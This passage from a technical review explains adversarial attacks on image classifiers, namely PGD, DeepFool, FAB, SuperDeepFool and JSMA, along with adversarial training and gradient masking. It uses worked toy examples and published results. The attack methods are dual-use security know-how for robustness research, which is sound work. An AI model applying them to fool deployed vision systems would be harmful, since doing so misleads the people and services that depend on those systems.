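Goodfellow et al. also checked whether different models make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax model both misclassified an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is far less linear, agreed with maxout in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner wrote that the linearity hypothesis "appears to be true".

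In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument from dimension. Adding inputs makes the perturbation's effect larger, but the original score w·x grows too, and their ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took almost the same change per pixel at both sizes.

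*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) makes a different assumption about the original score. It considers a typical point of length √n, where the contributions to a linear score largely cancel and leave a score about as large as the length of w. A perturbation of length about 1 can then reverse the score's sign, and this length is a shrinking fraction of √n as n grows. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so their contributions add up instead. More inputs therefore make a linear model more fragile only if they add information that the existing inputs lack.

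Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In both classes the left half of the image is noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker who follows its gradient has to turn the black half grey and then white, which produces a genuine image of the other class. They argue instead that adversarial examples arise when the boundary tilts along directions in which natural images hardly vary, so that it still separates the data well but lies very close to them.

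*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tests the linearity hypothesis more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper gives an algorithm that finds every point on a line where the network passes from one linear piece to the next. Images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the network changed pieces more often in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The hypothesis is therefore not strictly true, since no single linear function covers the whole step, but it may still hold approximately because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes.

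Montanari and Wu prove that, for fully connected networks with random weights, one step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs and the width grow. The step also becomes negligibly short compared with the length of the image vector. An earlier proof, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), required a limit on the network's width. The newer proof removes that limit and requires the network to be roughly linear only along the gradient. Both results apply to untrained networks and to steps along the gradient rather than its sign.

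Approximate linearity therefore explains fairly well why a single gradient step so often works, but not why trained networks' decision boundaries lie so close to natural images. The black-and-white example shows that linear models don't always have this problem.

### Many small steps

The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method. It works as follows:

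1. Start at the original image, x_0 = x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image x_k.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and inside the valid pixel range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the set number of steps is done.

As a formula:

x_{k+1} = Clip_{x,ε}(x_k + α·sign(∇J(x_k, y)))

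Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixel values from 0 to 255 and used a step size of α = 1. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This lets a pixel reach the edge of its allowed range with a few steps to spare. A targeted version computes the loss for a target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. They chose the class to which the network gave the lowest probability as the target, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another.

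Carlini and Wagner's summary gives a different version of the iterated method. It starts from x_0 = 0, an all-black image, and clips each step instead of the accumulated change, so the total change could exceed ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the method as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm for optimisation under constraints. After each step, PGD moves the point to the nearest one that the constraints allow. Under an L∞ limit this projection is the clipping in step 4, and under an L2 limit it shortens any perturbation longer than the limit. The attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to gradient descent on its negative.

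PGD's main change was to start at a random point within ε of the image x. The attacker can run it again from other random points and keep the best result. The update formula in the PGD paper mistakenly shows the gradient at x, which would make every step repeat the first. The gradient should be taken at the current point x_k.

The four-pixel classifier shows the clipping at work. Take ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 and a random starting perturbation of (0.10, −0.05, −0.15, 0.05). The loss gradient is positive in every pixel at every point, so each step adds 0.1 to all four, and clipping cuts anything above 0.2:

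| After step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random start) | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

PGD ends exactly where FGSM arrived in one step. On a linear classifier whose gradient never changes sign, the extra work gains nothing.

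Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on MNIST with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. To see how much the starting point matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

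### Why one step fails

A single step goes wrong when the slope at the image is a poor guide to the loss at distance ε. Consider one pixel and a wrong class whose margin over the right one is

−0.5 + 10δ − 20·max(0, δ − 0.1)

The max term is a ReLU, the non-linear function used in most image networks. At δ = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.2 moves to δ = 0.2. The margin there is −0.5, the same as at the start, so the attack fails. Two steps of 0.05 reach δ = 0.1, where the margin is +0.5 and the label is wrong. FGSM skips over the adversarial examples in between because it always takes the full step and computes the gradient only once.

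On ImageNet, too, a one-step attack can do worse when ε is larger. This means the attack isn't finding the best perturbation, because a larger ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class left an ordinary Inception v3 network with 27.2% accuracy at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16. At ε = 16, FGSM caused errors on 65% of images and the basic iterative method on 78%.

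In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured how much the best direction differs from the first gradient by comparing one-step and multi-step perturbations. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.13 on a standard Inception v3. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient.

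FGSM is cruder than the basic iterative method, but in one experiment its adversarial images held up better when printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues, in the first use of the basic iterative method, printed images from both attacks on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. At ε = 16, the network correctly classified 36.3% of the FGSM images from the files and 36.4% from the photographs. For the basic iterative method, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 49.0%, probably because the process destroys its finer adjustments. Each figure comes from only about 100 images, with a different random selection for each attack. FGSM images also tend to transfer better to other networks.

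### Training on the attack's own examples

FGSM was fast enough to make adversarial training practical, whereas L-BFGS had been too slow. In adversarial training, a network learns the correct labels of new adversarial examples generated throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on the original and altered images. This reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its wrong predictions were still highly confident.

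Kurakin and colleagues then scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet and found that its protection was narrow. At ε = 16, their trained Inception v3 was 73.9% accurate against the one-step attack it had trained on, but only 1.5% accurate against the iterated version of that attack. Another network, trained and tested with FGSM, was more accurate on attacked images (87.0%) than on clean ones (76.6%). Kurakin and colleagues call this "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the network can learn to infer the label from the resulting pattern.

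Tramèr and colleagues identified a second way that training on one-step examples can fail. A network can lower its loss on these examples by becoming robust, or by making its loss curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there is little use to an attacker, which is called gradient masking. On an ImageNet network trained with one-step examples, the similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell to 0.02. A one-step attack with full access to that network caused a 26.6% error rate, while images made on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. An attacker with full access should not do worse than one without it, so the network's gradients had become misleading. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient restored much of the attack's strength.

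Mądry and colleagues instead trained on PGD examples. They described training as a min-max problem, in which the attack looks for the perturbation with the highest loss and training adjusts the weights to make that highest loss as small as possible:

minimise over the weights: average of max J(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, so a test with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points. On MNIST, accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

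PGD training requires several extra passes through the network for every batch, so researchers kept trying to make single-step training work. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that FGSM with a random start can rival PGD training, but only for certain step sizes and architectures. In its experiments, the method often led to masked gradients and no robustness against attacks that don't use gradients.

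### PGD in recent evaluations

FGSM is now too weak to support a claim of robustness by itself, but PGD remains a standard test. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, are variants of PGD. Researchers also use PGD as the optimiser in attacks they design for a particular defence.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked defences that compress and reconstruct each ImageNet picture before classification to try to remove the perturbation. By default, they used ten steps of PGD under an L∞ limit. In the white-box version, they computed gradients through the compressor and the classifier together. In another version, they ran the real compressor forwards but took the gradient from a second network trained to imitate it, in case the compressor was masking its gradients.

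At ε = 8/255, the strongest of these attacks reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy to 0.24% when JPEG compression was the defense, and to about 21% when the defense was one of two compressors that fill in realistic detail. Räber and colleagues argue that this remaining robustness is not due to gradient masking. Ten steps is fairly few to support that conclusion, since Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost another four points of accuracy when the attack went from 7 to 20 steps.

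## DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary

DeepFool, like L-BFGS, is a minimum-norm attack, but it accepts any wrong label and has no penalty constant to tune. It treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the distance to each rival class's boundary, and steps to the nearest one. On a linear classifier, one step gives the smallest possible adversarial perturbation. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeat the step until the label changes.

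### From a plane to a polyhedron

A linear classifier with two classes has a single logit margin, f(x) = w·x + b, and a flat boundary where f(x) = 0. As in the L-BFGS example, the shortest path to the boundary runs along the margin's gradient, here w, so the smallest perturbation that reaches it is

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖_2²

Its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_2.

With more classes, each rival class k has its own margin over the original label y, m_k(x) = Z_k(x) − Z_y(x), with its own gradient g_k and its own flat boundary. Together these boundaries enclose the region where the classifier outputs y, which is a convex polyhedron. The shortest way out leads through the nearest face:

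l = the class k ≠ y with the smallest |m_k(x)| / ‖g_k‖_2

δ = |m_l(x)| g_l / ‖g_l‖_2²

On the grey four-pixel image, B's boundary is 0.30 away and C's is 0.40 away, so DeepFool moves the image to B's boundary with δ = (0.3, 0, 0, 0). This is the exact minimum perturbation, slightly smaller than the one L-BFGS found.

### Repeating the step on a real network

In a deep network the polyhedron is only an approximation, and it changes as the image moves. The algorithm therefore runs in a loop:

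1. Compute the margin m_k and its gradient g_k at the current image for every class k other than y.
2. Find the class l whose estimated boundary is nearest.
3. Add the perturbation that would reach that boundary if the network were linear.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to step 1.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

A one-pixel example shows why the last step is needed. Suppose the only rival class has the margin −0.16 + δ − δ², which reaches zero at δ = 0.2. The slope at the start is 1, so DeepFool first moves to δ = 0.16, where the margin is still −0.026. The slope there is 0.68, and the next two steps reach 0.198 and 0.19999. These steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool needs the extra 2% to get across.

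On the four-pixel image, the same factor lengthens the perturbation to (0.306, 0, 0, 0). The classifier then gives B a probability of about 43% and A about 42%. Near-ties like this are normal for DeepFool because it stops as soon as the predicted class changes.

With two classes, the loop is Newton's method, the classical way of finding where a function equals zero. It usually needs few steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report fewer than three, and *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025) reports averages between 1.6 and 1.9 for two larger networks on reduced versions of ImageNet. Each step needs a gradient for every rival class, which would mean 999 gradients on ImageNet. By default, the official code considers only the ten highest-scoring classes, so it can miss a nearer boundary that belongs to another class.

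### Distance in other norms

The same reasoning works for other norms once the divisor changes. The margin is the gap that the attacker has to close, and the divisor is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can close. Under L2, the best such perturbation points along the gradient and raises the margin by the gradient's L2 length. Under L∞, a perturbation of size 1 can move every pixel by 1, so the gains add up to the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the gradient's L1 norm. Mathematicians call the norm in the divisor the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give the general formula:

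Lp distance to class k = |m_k(x)| / ‖g_k‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

L2 is its own dual, and L∞ pairs with L1. The L∞ version of the DeepFool step is

δ = |m_l(x)| sign(g_l) / ‖g_l‖_1

On the four-pixel image, the margin gradients are (4, 0, 0, 0) for B and (2, 2, 2, 2) for C, with L1 norms of 4 and 8. The L∞ distances are 1.2/4 = 0.30 for B and 1.6/8 = 0.20 for C, so DeepFool now moves to C and raises every pixel by 0.2. FGSM reaches the same point, but only if the attacker knows to set ε to 0.2.

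### The measurements of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three attacks by the relative size of their perturbations, ‖δ‖_2 / ‖x‖_2, averaged over the test images. A value of 0.20 means the perturbation vector is a fifth as long as the image vector. The times are per image, on a laptop for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a graphics card for ImageNet.

| Network | DeepFool | Time | FGSM | Time | L-BFGS | Time |
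|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 110 ms | 1.0 | 20 ms | 0.25 | over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 50 ms | 0.39 | 10 ms | 0.12 | over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 1,100 ms | 0.12 | 180 ms | 0.024 | over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 220 ms | 0.13 | 50 ms | 0.039 | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet 2012) | 0.0027 | 510 ms | 0.035 | 50 ms | – | – |
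| GoogLeNet (ImageNet 2012) | 0.0019 | 800 ms | 0.047 | 80 ms | – | – |

DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than L-BFGS, and its perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter. According to the paper, a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool the ImageNet networks, but the averages in the table are closer to 370 and 530 times smaller.

The gap to FGSM looks much larger, partly because the comparison uses L2, and FGSM's method of changing every pixel by the same amount is inefficient in that norm. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM's perturbations were three to five times as large as DeepFool's in L2, but about two to three times as large in L∞.

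The DeepFool paper also used a single ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool's figure averages a separate distance for each image. In the earlier example, the smallest successful perturbations for the five images were 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09. Their average is 0.042, but a single ε has to be 0.09 to fool the network on at least 90% of them. Two attacks that were equally good on every one of these images would therefore get scores that differ by about a factor of two.

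Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through altered training images. DeepFool's images made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust and slightly lowered the test error of all four networks. FGSM's images raised the test error of all four (from 11.5% to 21.2% for Network in Network) and made some less robust. The researchers attribute this to the size of FGSM's perturbations, and robustness did drop when they trained on DeepFool perturbations scaled to two or three times their length. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool, so the networks might have done worse against a stronger attack.

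### Why the perturbation may not be the smallest

DeepFool no longer counts as accurate. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues give an attack a score of 100 if it always matches the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found. On five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them defended, the Foolbox version of DeepFool scored 40.6 in L2 and 46.8 in L∞, while the best attacks scored 92.9 and 97.6. Even FGSM scored 62.9 in L∞, because the benchmark searches for the smallest working ε separately for each image. DeepFool still takes less computation than the top-ranked attack in L2, using about 500 forward and backward passes per image compared with about 2,000.

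Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is a greedy algorithm and may not find the smallest perturbation. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) examined how it misses that perturbation, using the fact that the smallest perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle.

DeepFool often ends too far beyond the boundary. When its perturbations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were shrunk, most of the wrong labels remained until the perturbations were down to about 90% of their length. The deliberate 2% overshoot explains only a small part of this. Mikołajczyk and colleagues added a stage that moves back and forth along the last step, halving the distance each time, without computing new gradients. It shortened the average perturbation by 2% to 31%, depending on the network and dataset, and roughly doubled the running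 time.

The perturbation can also point in the wrong direction, because each step moves towards the boundary nearest to the current image, with no correction back towards the original. A perturbation that meets the boundary at a right angle has a cosine of 1 with the margin gradient. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet, but only 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a Wide ResNet.

DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point even when the input has only two pixels. Suppose the rival class has the margin −0.2 + δ_1 + 5δ_1δ_2. The gradient at the start is (1, 0), so DeepFool changes only the first pixel and reaches the boundary at (0.2, 0). The gradient there is (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the perturbation. The nearest boundary point is at about (0.145, 0.075), which is 0.164 from the start, compared with 0.2 for the point DeepFool finds.

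### FAB and SuperDeepFool

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack corrects the drift by projecting both the current image and the original onto the estimated boundary at each step. The next image is a weighted average of the two projections, with at most 10% of the weight on the original's projection in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. After finding an adversarial example, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and searches again, keeping the closest adversarial example it has found.

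FAB also accounts for the pixel range when it computes a step, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and clips afterwards, which can leave the image short of the boundary. The four-pixel image (0.5, 0.95, 0.3, 0.25) has the same logits as the grey one, so DeepFool's L∞ step again raises every pixel by 0.2. Clipping then holds the second pixel at 1, which leaves C's margin over A at −0.3. FAB's projection instead raises the other three pixels by 0.25, just enough to reach the boundary.

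Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy over several networks and five budgets per network. A lower average means a stronger attack. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Data | Norm | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | L2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | L∞ | 35.6% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
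| Restricted ImageNet | L2 | 45.7% | 31.8% | 33.2% |

PGD and FAB used 100 random restarts on the smaller images and 10 on the larger ones, while DeepFool ran once, so it did worse partly because it used less computation.

DeepFool divides a margin by its gradient. If a network multiplies all its logits by a constant, both quantities grow equally and the step stays the same. The same scaling can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero. One defended CIFAR-10 network kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. After Croce and Hein divided its logits by a million, PGD cut accuracy to 2.5% with the better of two step sizes. FAB, which also divides a margin by its gradient, cut accuracy to 0.3% on the original network.

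SuperDeepFool changes less of the original algorithm. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, takes the margin gradient w at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

δ ← (δ·w / ‖w‖_2²) w

It then runs DeepFool again from the new point. In the two-pixel case, the new point is (0.1, 0.1), which replaces (0.2, 0) and is short of the boundary. The next DeepFool step crosses the boundary at (0.13, 0.11), where the length is 0.170, and another round reduces it to 0.165.

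On real networks Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report these median L2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets:

| Attack | Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
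| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool's main advantage over FAB is speed, since their distances are nearly equal. Its gain over DeepFool on CIFAR-10 may be smaller than the table shows. Elsewhere the same paper reports a DeepFool distance of 0.19 on a normally trained Wide ResNet, or 0.16 after a line search back to the boundary, so the improvement is roughly twofold instead of threefold. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, SuperDeepFool reduced the median L∞ distance from 0.031 to 0.019 and from 0.043 to 0.027.

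### Adding a target

DeepFool, as published, is untargeted because it moves the input towards whichever class has the nearest decision boundary and stops at the first wrong label. Papernot and colleagues state in their description of the CleverHans library that DeepFool can't be used for targeted attacks, although some survey tables list it as targeted.

*Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a targeted variant that moves towards the target class t at every step, without comparing distances, and stops only when the network outputs t. With C as the target on the four-pixel image, the L2 version moves to C's boundary even though B's is nearer.

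Fixing the target class t also means the attack can stall. The length of each step depends only on the target's margin over the original class. If that margin reaches zero while another class outranks both, the steps shrink to almost nothing and the label never becomes t. Gajjar (2022) proposed a Targeted DeepFool in *Generating Targeted Adversarial Attacks and Assessing their Effectiveness* and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* that the basic form of Gajjar's attack could get stuck, which they attribute to curved boundaries, and that a recursive form restarts from the altered image. Their variant lets the attacker set a minimum probability for the target class, so that the attack doesn't stop at a near-tie.

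In one version of FAB, Croce and Hein fix a likely class to move toward, which avoids computing a gradient for every class on ImageNet. The attack accepts any wrong label, so it is still untargeted.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested a properly targeted SuperDeepFool on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Targeting raised the median distance from 0.11 to 0.22 and lowered the success rate from 100% to 98.2%. They have not yet worked out why the attack fails on the remaining images.

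## JSMA, which changes a small number of pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a targeted white-box attack that tries to keep the L0 norm of the perturbation small. It changes only a few pixels but pushes each one to the end of its range. By comparison, FGSM changes nearly every pixel by a small amount, and DeepFool's L2 steps usually spread the change over much of the image. Papernot and colleagues expected limiting the number of changes to help most with inputs such as malware, which an attacker can't alter as freely as an image.

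### Why a pixel count gives no slope to follow

Raising a pixel by 0.001 adds as much to the L0 norm as raising it by the full range, so the norm is flat except where the change to a pixel is zero, where it jumps. If an attacker added this norm to a loss, as L-BFGS adds the L2 norm, the norm's gradient would never help the optimiser reduce the number of changed pixels.

Trying every set of pixels isn't possible, since there are about 8 × 10^56 ways to choose 32 pixels from an MNIST image. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest set that fools the network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

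With two classes and a linear margin, it is easy to choose which pixels to change. Each pixel contributes separately, so the attacker can calculate how much each one would add to the margin if pushed to its limit, then change the pixels with the largest contributions first. JSMA applies the same greedy approach to deep networks, where there are several classes and the contributions shift after every change.

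### The saliency map and the loop

JSMA first computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. These derivatives form the Jacobian, a matrix with ten rows and 784 columns for an MNIST network. Each row is the input gradient of one class's output. Papernot and colleagues compute the matrix layer by layer from the pixels to the outputs, but ten backward passes, one per class, would give the same result.

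For a target class t, the attack reduces each column to two numbers:

α_i = ∂Z_t/∂x_i

β_i = Σ ∂Z_j/∂x_i, summed over every class j other than t

The first is the rate at which the target's logit rises as pixel i gets brighter, and the second is the combined rate for all the other logits. The saliency map then gives each pixel a score:

S_i = α_i·|β_i| if α_i > 0 and β_i < 0, and otherwise S_i = 0

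A pixel scores only if brightening it raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the others. A second map, with both inequalities reversed, finds pixels to darken. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pixel still in the search.
3. Change the highest-scoring pixel by θ and clip it to the valid range. With θ = 1, the pixel goes straight to its maximum.
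4. Remove the pixel from the search if it has reached 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the network outputs t, if the number of changed pixels has reached a preset maximum, or if no usable pixel remains. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The attack never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary.

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions, so they score pairs instead, adding the two pixels' derivatives before applying the test. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Each fails on its own, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a high score. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Larger groups would allow more pixels to pass the test, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

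### One pixel for B, two for C

The single-pixel version is easy to follow on the grey four-pixel image:

| Target | α for pixels 1 to 4 | β for pixels 1 to 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −3, −3, −3 | 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |

Only pixel 1 qualifies for target B. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 takes B's margin over A from −1.2 to 0.8, so changing one pixel is enough. A rise of just over 0.3 would also have worked, with the same L0 norm.

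For target C, the map excludes pixel 1 because brightening it raises B's logit by more than it lowers A's. The other three pixels have equal scores. Brightening one of them leaves C's margin over A at −0.6, and brightening a second brings it to 0.4, which changes the label to C. Excluding pixel 1 was right here, because brightening it and one other pixel would have produced the label B.

The pair version also needs two pixels for C. For B, it must change pixel 1 together with another pixel that adds nothing to B's margin over A, even though changing pixel 1 alone would be enough.

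### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues write their formulas in terms of the network's output probabilities, but their code differentiates the logits, because softmax can make the derivatives extreme. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F.

JSMA-Z can fail for a reason unrelated to the classifier's behavior. Adding 1.5(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) to all three logits of the four-pixel classifier leaves every margin and softmax output unchanged, but the logit gradients become (0, 0, 0, 0) for A, (4, 0, 0, 0) for B and (2, 2, 2, 2) for C. With C as the target, β is now 4 for pixel 1 and 0 for the others, so no pixel gets a positive score. Target B fails too, because brightening pixel 1 now raises the sum of the other two logits. Scoring pairs doesn't help with either target.

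JSMA-F doesn't have this problem. Probabilities sum to 1, so the other classes together lose whatever the target gains. β_i is therefore always −α_i, and the score is the square of the target's derivative wherever that derivative is positive. On both forms of the classifier, JSMA-F reaches B with one pixel and C with two.

In real networks, JSMA-Z also gives too much weight to classes that the network has no chance of predicting. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that, if brightened, would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15. JSMA-Z won't brighten this pixel, even though the least likely class would still have almost no probability.

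In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), Combey, Loison and colleagues reduce this effect by multiplying each rival's derivative by that rival's probability. A second variant also multiplies the derivatives by the distance each pixel can still move, so that the attack avoids changing pixels that are already bright. On CIFAR-10 test images, the success rate was 84.9% for JSMA, 95.0% for the first variant and 97.0% for the second, and the average number of changed values was 46, 39 and 37 respectively. Neither variant fixes the four-pixel failure, because the weighted sum for pixels 2 to 4 is still zero.

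Experiments have given conflicting results on which version changes fewer pixels. With random targets, Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA-Z changed an average of 56 pixels on MNIST and JSMA-F changed 45, but on CIFAR-10 the averages were 58 and 110. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, counted only the easiest target for each image and found that JSMA-F changed far fewer pixels than JSMA-Z on both datasets, with 17.9 against 52.0 on MNIST and 15.5 against 42.2 on CIFAR-10.

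JSMA-F stops working when the network's output probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their derivatives vanish. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to block attacks, produces such outputs. Wiyatno and Xu's softmax version succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST digits against this defense, and their logit version succeeded on 100%. Carlini and Wagner, however, report that both versions fail against it.

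### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet that classified 99.41% of MNIST test digits correctly. They took 10,000 images each from the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Each attack could change two pixels per step for up to 56 steps, or at most 112 of the image's 784 pixels.

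The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time and took less than a second per image. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Including the failures, the average was 4.44%.

The attack succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts when it darkened pixels instead of brightening them. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves the network less information to misread. A simpler explanation may be that most pixels in an MNIST image are already black, so the attack has few left to darken.

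JSMA's success rate can differ by about ten points between networks that classify ordinary digits almost equally well. Combey and colleagues ran JSMA with the same pixel limit on their own LeNet, which had a test accuracy of 99.49%, and it succeeded 87.34% of the time. On another LeNet with 98.94% test accuracy, it succeeded 96.7% of the time. They attribute the lower rate to their first network being better, but its test accuracy was only 0.08 points above that of Papernot's network.

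### Which digits are hard to reach

With JSMA, images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, while 1 and 7 were very hard. The attack only added ink in these tests, which may be why it was hard to produce a 1, a digit with very little ink.

Papernot and colleagues measured the hardness of each pair of source class s and target class t by combining distortion with success rate:

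H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here ε is the average share of pixels changed when the attack succeeds at rate τ. They estimated the integral by running the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. For the harder pairs, most of the extra distortion was needed to make the network stop classifying the image as the original digit. After that, reaching the target took about as many changes as for other pairs.

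They also wanted to predict hardness without running the whole attack. Their "adversarial distance" uses only the first saliency map:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of pixels with a positive score) / (number of pixels)

Averaged over MNIST class pairs, this distance roughly follows the measured hardness, but it can be wrong for a single image. On the four-pixel image, the distance is 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, yet B requires changing one pixel and C requires changing two. This happens because the distance depends only on how many pixels would help, not on how much each one helps.

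### What people saw

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. The main experiment allowed the attack to set at most 112 of an image's 784 pixels (14.29%) to full brightness. People named about 90% of the altered digits correctly when the attack stayed within that limit and 71% when it exceeded the limit.

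People recognized the digits more easily when the attack changed each pixel less. When θ was between −0.7 and 0.7, they named the altered digits about as well as the originals, but the attack had to change more pixels.

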